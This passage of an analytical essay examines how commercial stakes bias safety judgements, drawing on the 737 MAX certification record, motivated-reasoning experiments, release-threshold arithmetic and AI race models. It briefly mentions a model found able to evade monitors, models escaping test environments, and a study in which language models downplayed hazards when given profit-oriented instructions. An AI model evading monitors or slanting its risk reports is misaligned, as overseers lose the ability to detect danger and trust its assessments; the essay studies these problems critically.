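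The main difference from Challenger is that the FAA never had the chance to accept or reject the ten-second result, whereas the drift that Vaughan described took place largely in the open. Concealment does not explain everything, because FAA managers also overruled at least 18 of their own officials on whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable.

### Between the crashes

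After the Lion Air crash, the evidence could be read as implicating either the MAX's software or the airline. The software, MCAS, had a dangerous flaw, but the airline had a poor safety record, a mechanic had just fitted a second-hand sensor, and a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely the day before with the same fault. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive about the aircraft's nose being pushed down. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from an earlier draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

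The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged, and completed the analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the result at 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

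The estimate implies roughly one crash for every 14,000 years of service by a single aircraft. With fewer than 400 aircraft flying, the implied chance of another crash in the next three months was below 1%. An official who trusted that estimate could reasonably have preferred a quick repair to grounding a new fleet.

But the estimate depended on how pilots responded. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 99 crews out of 100 to follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. Boeing's own test pilot had failed to do that in 2012. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault on a passenger flight. One crashed, and the other recovered with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. If half of all crews failed and the estimate rose in proportion, the chance of a crash within three months would be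 about 30%. The two cases did not support a figure of 99%, though they are far too few to establish a rate and neither crew had read the directive.

The second crash came 97 days after the analysis. Ethiopian investigators found that the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive advised. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

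The FAA had defended its delay by saying it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. In testimony that May, the FAA (2019) described its response to both crashes as "fact-based, data-driven". That standard put the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the aircraft, just as the burden had fallen on those who wanted to delay Challenger's launch the evening before. FAA reviewers had begun to doubt the assumptions about pilots' reaction times in a draft dated 8 February, but the draft was still with management when the second aircraft crashed.

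### Boeing's defence, and who else was at fault

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the FAA. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators, described it as new and disclosed its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version on test flights. The committee accepts that the FAA received some of this information. However, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated important certification documents after the redesign, and that separate FAA offices had received details in fragments. The FAA's draft review found that Boeing had broken no certification rules, which, if correct, means the rules allowed Boeing to withhold its most worrying test result.

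Boeing said its experts had considered repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and judged that pilots could manage them with familiar procedures. Qualified people did make this judgement, and the crew that landed safely did use such a procedure. But Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had never tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to unintended activation would affect pilots. Both crews that crashed faced several alarms at once.

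Accident investigators found fault with others besides Boeing. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, five of which concerned the design, its certification and what Boeing told pilots. Three concerned the sensor and maintenance: a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, investigators could not confirm that the mechanic had tested it properly, and the previous crew had left the most important symptoms out of the log. The last was the crew's difficulty managing the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

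These findings don't excuse the flaws in Boeing's analysis. Poor repairs, missing log entries and confused crews are ordinary events in airline service, and a safety assessment that depends on pilots has to allow for them.

The legal record supports part of the committee's case. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual to stand trial. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a judge granted the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case against Boeing before trial, although he disagreed with it.

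Civil cases have continued. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reported in July 2026 that an appeals court had stopped investors from suing as a class over the alleged concealment of safety problems, because they had not met the standards for a class action. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). His widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for that crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Payments to the victims' estates from a $444.5 million fund were due to begin in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

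### Looking for the untested assumption

A reader can start answering question 4, about untested assumptions, by looking for the one belief that would overturn the conclusion if it were false. For MCAS, it was the belief that pilots would respond quickly. If they would not, neither the "major" classification nor the use of a single sensor was justified.

The next step is to check how the assumption held up in tests, especially in the worst cases, because some crews need more than ten seconds even when the average is four. It also matters whether the tests still apply. Boeing changed MCAS substantially but kept relying on its conclusions about the weaker version. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on old tests of its safeguards after giving the model new tools or more autonomy.

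Two analyses may also offer less reassurance than they seem to because they share an assumption. Boeing's classification and the FAA's forecast came from different organisations, but both depended on pilots reacting in time. A developer might similarly argue that a model is unlikely to misbehave because it rarely did so in tests, and that monitors would catch it if it did. If the developer used the same monitors to count misbehaviour in the tests, any kind of misbehaviour they can't detect would weaken both arguments.

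Boeing kept the ten-second result inside the company, but OpenAI has at least published its equivalent, the finding that GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI accounts for that finding when it later argues for release, and whether it repeats the test when the model or the monitors change.

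## How a stake in the answer changes the reading of evidence

The Challenger and 737 MAX records show what people decided, but not what they would have decided with nothing at stake. Researchers can get closer to that answer with experiments in which they give two groups the same evidence, give each group a reason to want a different conclusion, and compare the results.

### Why ambiguity leaves room for bias

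In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that people who want a particular conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't find one. This search is biased because they draw on only some of what they know, and they don't notice that their wishes guide the selection. They therefore keep an "illusion of objectivity", even though they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

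A justification is easier to find when the evidence is ambiguous. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. Good work can mean many things, so each professor can choose a flattering definition. People show no discernible bias when they rate their own punctuality, a trait that leaves little room for interpretation. Similarly, an AI developer has more latitude in deciding whether a model gives novices "meaningfully" more help than in deciding whether it exceeded a score fixed in advance. This is one reason to ask question 1, whether the developer wrote the standard before it knew the result.

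Another psychologist, Thomas Gilovich, said that people ask whether they *can* believe a result they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. One good reason is enough for them to accept the first, and one flaw is enough for them to reject the second. Most safety tests have both a flaw and a good reason to believe the result.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed the difference in 1992 with a fake medical test. They had students dip a strip of paper in saliva, and told one group that a colour change meant good news and another that it meant bad news. The paper never changed colour, which was bad news for the first group. Students in that group waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

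The research behind Kunda's account is uneven. Her most extensive evidence came from experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. In 2024 a group of 39 laboratories repeated one of the standard dissonance experiments and did not find its main effect. Studies of how people on one side of a dispute read evidence are closer to a developer's situation.

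### Reading a court file from one side

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated over a road accident. The economist David Autor describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side lost $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they didn't settle in time, they had to accept the judge's figure.

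Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file, while the others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their side while reading, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who found out afterwards. Everyone had a side by the time they negotiated, so the difference came from how they had read the file. Autor describes the hypothesis as being that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

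Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success. The direction of the original result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

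In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce this bias. They gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Of the pairs who did this, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the rest. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was about $4,700 among the pairs who listed weaknesses and about $21,800 among the rest. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

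Law students showed the same pattern when the question was legal rather than factual. In a classroom exercise reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. More than half of those randomly assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, while fewer than a fifth of their opponents did. Most had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. In the last two semesters, half the students also saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

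Spamann objects to calling this "motivated" reasoning, because the bias outlasts the role and therefore any motive. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner found the same persistence in *Role Induced Bias in Court*. Participants who had acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers still favoured their old side after the role ended, even when they expected a substantial payment for accurately predicting the court's ruling. The distinction matters in practice because, if people form a slanted picture while they work through the evidence, a company can't correct it by asking them to be neutral on the day of the decision.

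Professional negotiators may have the same problem. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also found self-serving judgements of fairness. The stakes were real, but the study was not an experiment, and Autor notes that the two sides may have been making strategic statements rather than reporting their beliefs. The order of events is the most relevant part of this research for AI developers, because the people who write a system card usually know which conclusion their employer would prefer before they see the results, like the students who learned their side first.

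### Auditors working for the company they check

Auditors resemble a developer's safety staff more closely than students playing litigants do. They check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company hires and pays them. For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor.

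Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Neither age nor years of experience changed the results. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. How favourably the auditors valued the items differed in the same direction, but not significantly. But the auditors had good reason to be careful. Their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. Real clients also influence auditors much more than a sentence in a questionnaire does.

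Moore and colleagues then tested whether people believed their own biased judgements. Paid volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, and afterwards gave an estimate of its value that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if the estimate was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the researchers repeated this with new volunteers, the gap was smaller but still clear, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

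The advisers knew their role had affected them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Advisers on a fixed fee showed much the same bias as those who shared in the client's gains, which suggests that working for one side can be enough to produce bias. The experiment had only 56 advisers and paid them a few dollars, so it can't show that money doesn't matter, and it is a poor guide to the effect of shares worth millions. A developer that gave its safety staff no shares might remove one source of pressure but leave the pressure that comes from working for the developer.

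### Judging a manager by a lucky result

Good luck can also make a poor decision look sound. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in a 2008 paper on near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not. They asked students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to judge a fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft. He had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw because he was under time pressure.

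Every participant read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be at an angle to the sun that let it keep sending data. In the third, the angle was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. Although the near miss had revealed a real flaw, participants rated the manager about as highly after it as after the clean success. They rated the manager much lower after the loss.

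In another experiment in the same paper, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that earlier drives had ended safely were more willing to take the risk. Some extra willingness may be reasonable, since safe drives can be evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these near misses mainly made the risk feel smaller, without changing participants' estimates of how likely damage was.

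In 2012, the same researchers and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how close it had come to disaster. In 2016, with Peter Madsen, they examined US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after those without. This is better evidence about organisations than any questionnaire, and it is partly encouraging. It also suggests that an AI developer is most likely to go wrong when a near miss doesn't look dangerous. The company may learn nothing when a monitor misses something harmless, whereas a model that breaks out of its test environment will alarm everyone.

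### Sponsors and their own drug trials

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence from real companies with a product to sell. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed it for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). They combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The pattern appears across many companies and treatments.

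The cause of this difference is harder to identify. A company may choose a weak competitor for the comparison, leave bad results unpublished, or fund trials only of drugs that already look promising. The last involves no bias. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual measures of study quality could not explain the difference, and sponsored studies even did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

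The comparison that best isolates interpretation comes from six of the papers, in which researchers checked whether each study's conclusions matched its own results. Agreement was 17% less common in sponsored studies. A reader of a system card can make the same check by reading the results and writing down a conclusion before reading the developer's.

Drug companies also work under rules that AI developers mostly lack. Many must register trials in advance, and regulators can ask for the underlying data. If their conclusions are still more favourable than their results justify, there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better with less supervision.

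### Building a case for a conclusion

The structure of a safety case could encourage this kind of bias. It starts with a claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and developers then assemble arguments and evidence to support it. Kunda described motivated reasoners as doing much the same thing. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and that the teams who build a system and its safety case may be biased. They want challengers, including some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

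Barrett and colleagues also show how little room for error such an argument has. They took a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. With 97% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 81%. Few people can reliably tell 97% from 99.3% when judging an uncertain future, so someone who wants the case to succeed can easily choose the higher number in good faith.

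People who rely on an unwritten overall judgement can be just as biased as those who write a safety case, and a written case at least gives critics particular steps to attack. The risk of bias is greatest when the same team writes the case, estimates how much confidence it deserves and decides which doubts to answer.

Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate an expert panel, so that other people can rerun the procedure and check the estimates. But a reproducible procedure can still be biased, especially if the models respond to what their operator seems to want.

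### When a model reads the evidence

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an ordinary business instruction changes how models judge signs of danger. The study gave eight models the role of assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products: OpenAI's o4-mini, xAI's Grok-3-Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6.

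Each model read one of three documents in which an employee offered a reassuring explanation of a worrying sign. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters but stayed below the number that required a report to the board. In another, the night shift had a far higher rate of near misses than the other shifts, and a manager attributed this to the shift's good reporting culture. In the third, a chemical was on the boundary between two hazard categories.

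Across 3,600 trials, So ran every combination of model, document and instruction 50 times. A panel of three other models judged whether each answer accepted the reassuring explanation without raising a concern.

| Instruction | Answers recommending that the board be told | Answers accepting the reassurance, compared with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No objective | 74.4% | – |
| Maximise profit, and avoid both needless alarms and missed risks | 60.5% | 6.8 percentage points more |
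| The same, with the costs of both errors spelled out | 66.0% | 5.4 percentage points more |

The models also rated the same evidence as less severe under both profit instructions. They sometimes chose "low" severity when given one of these instructions, but almost never without one. This result is less clear than it looks, because the form didn't specify whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business. Acknowledging this, So puts more weight on the recommendations to tell the board.

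The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without a profit instruction. The instruction changed how they used financial arguments. The share of answers using such arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%, while the share using them to support telling the board fell from 56% to 46%. Kunda described similar reasoning in people, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

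The effect on accepting the reassurance varied widely between models. It was about 21 percentage points for o4-mini and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. All eight models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models may be less affected, because in a follow-up the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it had more room to reason. But the follow-up used only 10 trials for each combination, too few to rely on.

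The models may simply have been obeying, since the main instruction asked them to put profit first and also warned against needless alarms. In a further test with four models, So removed that warning, and the profit instruction still made them 8.3 points more likely to accept the reassurance. An equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety made almost no difference, which he takes as evidence against simple obedience. That inference is not secure, because models that are already cautious might have little reason to change when told to be safe. Whether or not the models were simply obeying, the danger they report depends on the wording of an instruction that a manager who reads only the answer may never see.

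Developers use models to grade tests, monitor other models and summarise results. They are unlikely to tell a grader to maximise profit, but milder wording had similar effects in the same follow-up. "Efficiency" and "growth" each added 9.7 points, and "sound business judgment" added 7.2. A developer might tell a model to help prepare a release or to avoid wasting reviewers' time, and nobody has shown that such wording is harmless. Such a bias would also be hard to remove by averaging, because one model with one instruction can apply the same slant to thousands of transcripts, whereas ten employees may disagree about a transcript.

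### Expertise, accountability and concern for safety

Developers can reasonably reply that their evaluators know the subject and have to explain their conclusions, unlike students with half an hour to read a file. Many evaluators also took the job because they worry about AI.

Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias. The experienced auditors were as biased as the new ones. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people's values affect their view of evidence, notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes favour the results they hope for, through careful analysis as well as snap judgements. But in 2016 he and his colleagues reported that judges with opposing political values mostly agreed on how to read ambiguous laws, while members of the public divided along political lines. Judges share long training and settled methods for that task. Evaluators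 of AI models have far fewer settled methods, so their expertise probably protects them less.

Whether accountability works depends on when people learn of it and whom they must answer to. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Developers meet that condition when staff know from the start that they will have to publish a system card. Moore and colleagues explain that people who answer to someone with known preferences tend to move towards those preferences. An evaluator who mainly answers to an executive waiting to release the model therefore has a reason to say what the executive wants to hear. Expecting tough questions from outside experts gives an evaluator a reason to be accurate.

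Staff who joined because they fear AI may be the best protection of the three, because they want to find the danger that others would prefer to miss. But their concern does not guarantee a fair reading of the evidence. Spamann's students adopted their side's view within an hour, whatever they had thought before. Someone who believes the world is safer with their own company in the lead also has a sincere reason to hope its next model is ready. And a researcher who has built a career on finding dangerous behaviour has a stake in alarming results. A team with both kinds of motive will probably judge better than a team with only one, provided the worried members see all the evidence and can affect the decision.

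### Comparing the scrutiny of good and bad results

Question 5 is whether the developer examined welcome and unwelcome results equally hard. Outsiders can sometimes see whether it repeated the tests that went well or only those that went badly, though they can't observe how hard it thought about each result. Boeing never followed up on its test pilot's slow reaction but kept relying on the reassuring four-second figure.

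Extra testing after a bad result is not suspicious in itself, and in the case of GPT-6 Astra it led OpenAI to the more alarming conclusion. But a developer that keeps testing after bad results and stops at the first good one will eventually pass some dangerous models, even if the test is fair. Final scores alone don't reveal this, so readers of a system card also need the number of runs and the reasons for any repeats.

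Readers can also imagine the opposite result from the same test. If a developer dismisses a high score because the sample was small, they can ask whether it would have dismissed a low score for the same reason. In the biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, it is fair to discount the participants' guesses about working unaided. But the reassuring feasibility scores also depended on judgement, and a careful reader would want to know how well such scores predict success in a laboratory.

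Scrutinizing results equally doesn't always mean spending equal time on each. If a developer can recheck only one result before a release, it should usually recheck the reassuring one, since a mistake there could lead it to release a dangerous model.

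## How much a small bias changes a release decision

The biases in these experiments were often modest. A bias as small as the auditors' can change a close decision, though it will not make an obviously dangerous model look safe. The calculation below shows how, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for any real model.

### The release limit

Suppose a developer gains an amount B if it releases a model that turns out to be safe, loses an amount L if the model turns out to be dangerous, and gains and loses nothing if it holds the model back. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, that threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

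Doctors have long used the same kind of rule. *The threshold model revisited* explains Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the limit at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. The rule separates the evidence, which determines the probability, from the stakes, which determine the limit, and pressure can distort either the probability or the limit.

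### One warning, two readings

Before testing, the developer puts the probability of danger at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. A test then produces a warning that is four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The warning multiplies the odds by four, which makes them 4 to 19, or a probability of 17.4%. This is above the limit, so the developer holds the model.

Staff who want to release the model might find reasons to discount the warning, such as a small sample or an unrealistic task. If they decide that the warning is only twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the odds become 2 to 19, the probability is 9.5%, and the developer releases the model. The staff can still sincerely say that they took the warning seriously, because it led them to nearly double their estimate of the danger.

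The small bias leads to a large mistake. At 9.5%, the developer expects to gain about 0.05B from the release, but at the correct figure of 17.4%, it should expect to lose about 0.74B.

Halving the weight of this warning changes the decision only if the developer's starting estimate was between 2.7% and 5.3%. Below that range, the developer would release the model even if it gave the warning full weight, and above it, the developer would hold the model back either way. But small biases accumulate across warnings. A developer that starts at 1% and receives three independent warnings of this strength should reach 39%. If it halves the weight of each, it reaches only 7.5% and releases the model.

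### The same release without bias

A developer could also release the model after reading the warning correctly. Suppose a rival has already released a model with similar abilities, and the developer concludes that half the harm would happen anyway. It then counts only the harm its own release adds (the marginal risk). L falls from nine times B to 4.5 times B, and the limit rises to 18.2%, just above the 17.4% estimate.

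| What the developer assumes | Probability of danger | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 5%, gives the warning full weight | 17.4% | 10% | Hold |
| Gives the warning half weight | 9.5% | 10% | Release |
| Gives it full weight, but halves L | 17.4% | 18.2% | Release |
| Gives it full weight, but starts at 2.5% | 9.3% | 10% | Release |

An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell which of these three things happened. Any of them could be honest, since some warnings deserve less weight and some models start out safer. To judge, the outsider needs the written reasoning, which would show whether the developer chose its starting estimate and limit before the test, why it discounted the warning, and whether the rival's model can do the same things.

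*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates how such reasoning might work for cyberattacks. It separates the harm that would occur anyway from the harm a model adds, then estimates how much each way of releasing the model would limit that harm. As of June 2026, its estimates put public access to the most advanced models above the proposed acceptable range, and only internal use clearly below it. The paper describes these estimates as provisional, to be replaced when better data is available.

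### Quiet releases and repeated tests

Developers often have a record of earlier releases that caused no visible harm. Suppose a dangerous model causes a visible accident in only 2% of releases, and a developer has released ten similar models without one. If all ten were dangerous, there was an 82% chance of seeing no accident. That record therefore lowers the estimated probability that the new model is dangerous from 17.4% to only 14.7%. It would take 32 releases without an accident to bring the estimate below 10%, and even that assumes the earlier models would have shared any danger the new one has.

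Repeating a test can also mislead. If a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. If a safe model passes 80% of the time, one pass on a single attempt would cancel the earlier warning and lower the estimated risk from 17.4% back to 5%. Two failures followed by a pass would raise the estimate from 17.4% to 46%, but a developer that counted only the pass would release the model believing the risk was 5%.

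Real attempts are rarely independent. If the same flawed grader scores all three, they may pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one pass could stay close to 20%. Three passes would then be little more reassuring than one.

The number of tests needed also depends on how rare the harm is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives an equivalent release rule and applies it to a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure to approve the model if the harm rate is 1 in 100, which is feasible in existing practice, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000, which is not.

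### Outsiders and delay

So far L has included only the developer's losses. If people outside the company would lose ten times as much as the developer, the total loss is 99 times B and the limit falls to 1%. But outsiders also benefit from a safe model, and if their benefits were also ten times the developer's, the limit would return to 10%. The developer's own limit is too high only if its share of the losses would be smaller than its share of the benefits. That is plausible for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

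The calculation also assumes that a model held back now will never be released, when the usual alternative is to release it later. Suppose a few more months of work would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and would cost the developer a tenth of B. Releasing immediately then makes sense only if the probability of danger is below 1.1%. Delay can also harm users by slowing medical research or repairs to insecure software, and counting those harms would raise the limit. A developer that cites them should also explain how much of the benefit would be lost during the delay.

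### Five developers judging separately

Even if each developer rarely releases a dangerous system by mistake, the chance that at least one does can be high. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system, and each would wrongly clear it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous system is released is 41%. If a slight bias raises each error rate to 15%, that chance rises to 56%. To reduce the chance to 10%, every developer would need an error rate of about 2%.

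*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts if it estimates that the step would do good. The most optimistic estimate then decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate. In the paper's model, each estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a harmful step, at least one of four agents will go ahead about half the time.

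Honest errors would produce some harmful releases even if none of these agents were selfish or biased, so a harmful release is weak evidence that commercial pressure distorted the developer's judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group share their evidence, defer to a collective decision such as a majority vote, or set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. Under one set of assumptions, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value to be above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1. So a developer about to release something that its rivals have held back should consider what they may have noticed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who reason this way avoid the problem. But they need some idea of how many others face the same choice, and AI developers may not know what their rivals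 are holding back.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have helped mainly where people were otherwise too deferential. Excessive deference is unlikely to be the main problem among companies that earn money by releasing first.

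The 41% figure depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent. Developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of specialists, so they may miss the same dangers. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of any release would be only 10%, but if one developer released its system, all five would. Even when errors are independent, one wrongful release can lead to others, because the other four developers can point out that some of the harm will now happen anyway. If that halves L, they may release their own systems without misreading any test.

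### Racing with accurate information

Developers may also accept a danger they have estimated correctly because they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

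A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if this value is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases, and rises as capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

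Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Setting µ at 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increased the danger. When teams know that they are close in capability, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, when µ and enmity are both low, teams knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

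Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which allows luck to affect who wins. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and then compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

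Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, but real companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances steadily. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, depending on what the firms expect of each other. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable. Hidden progress on internal models makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. But in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where stopping is permanent, faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

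Researchers disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would restrain anyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that pausing can serve each country's own interest when a catastrophe would be worse for it than losing the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing continues, because everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it cancels out of each side's calculation. Much depends on whether one side's restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, because if it wouldn't, even an enormous loss gives neither side a reason to stop.

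*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. Yet a firm that credibly committed to going slower would lead its rivals to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule on speed, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1% when three labs are racing. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from another group's scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the level of risk.

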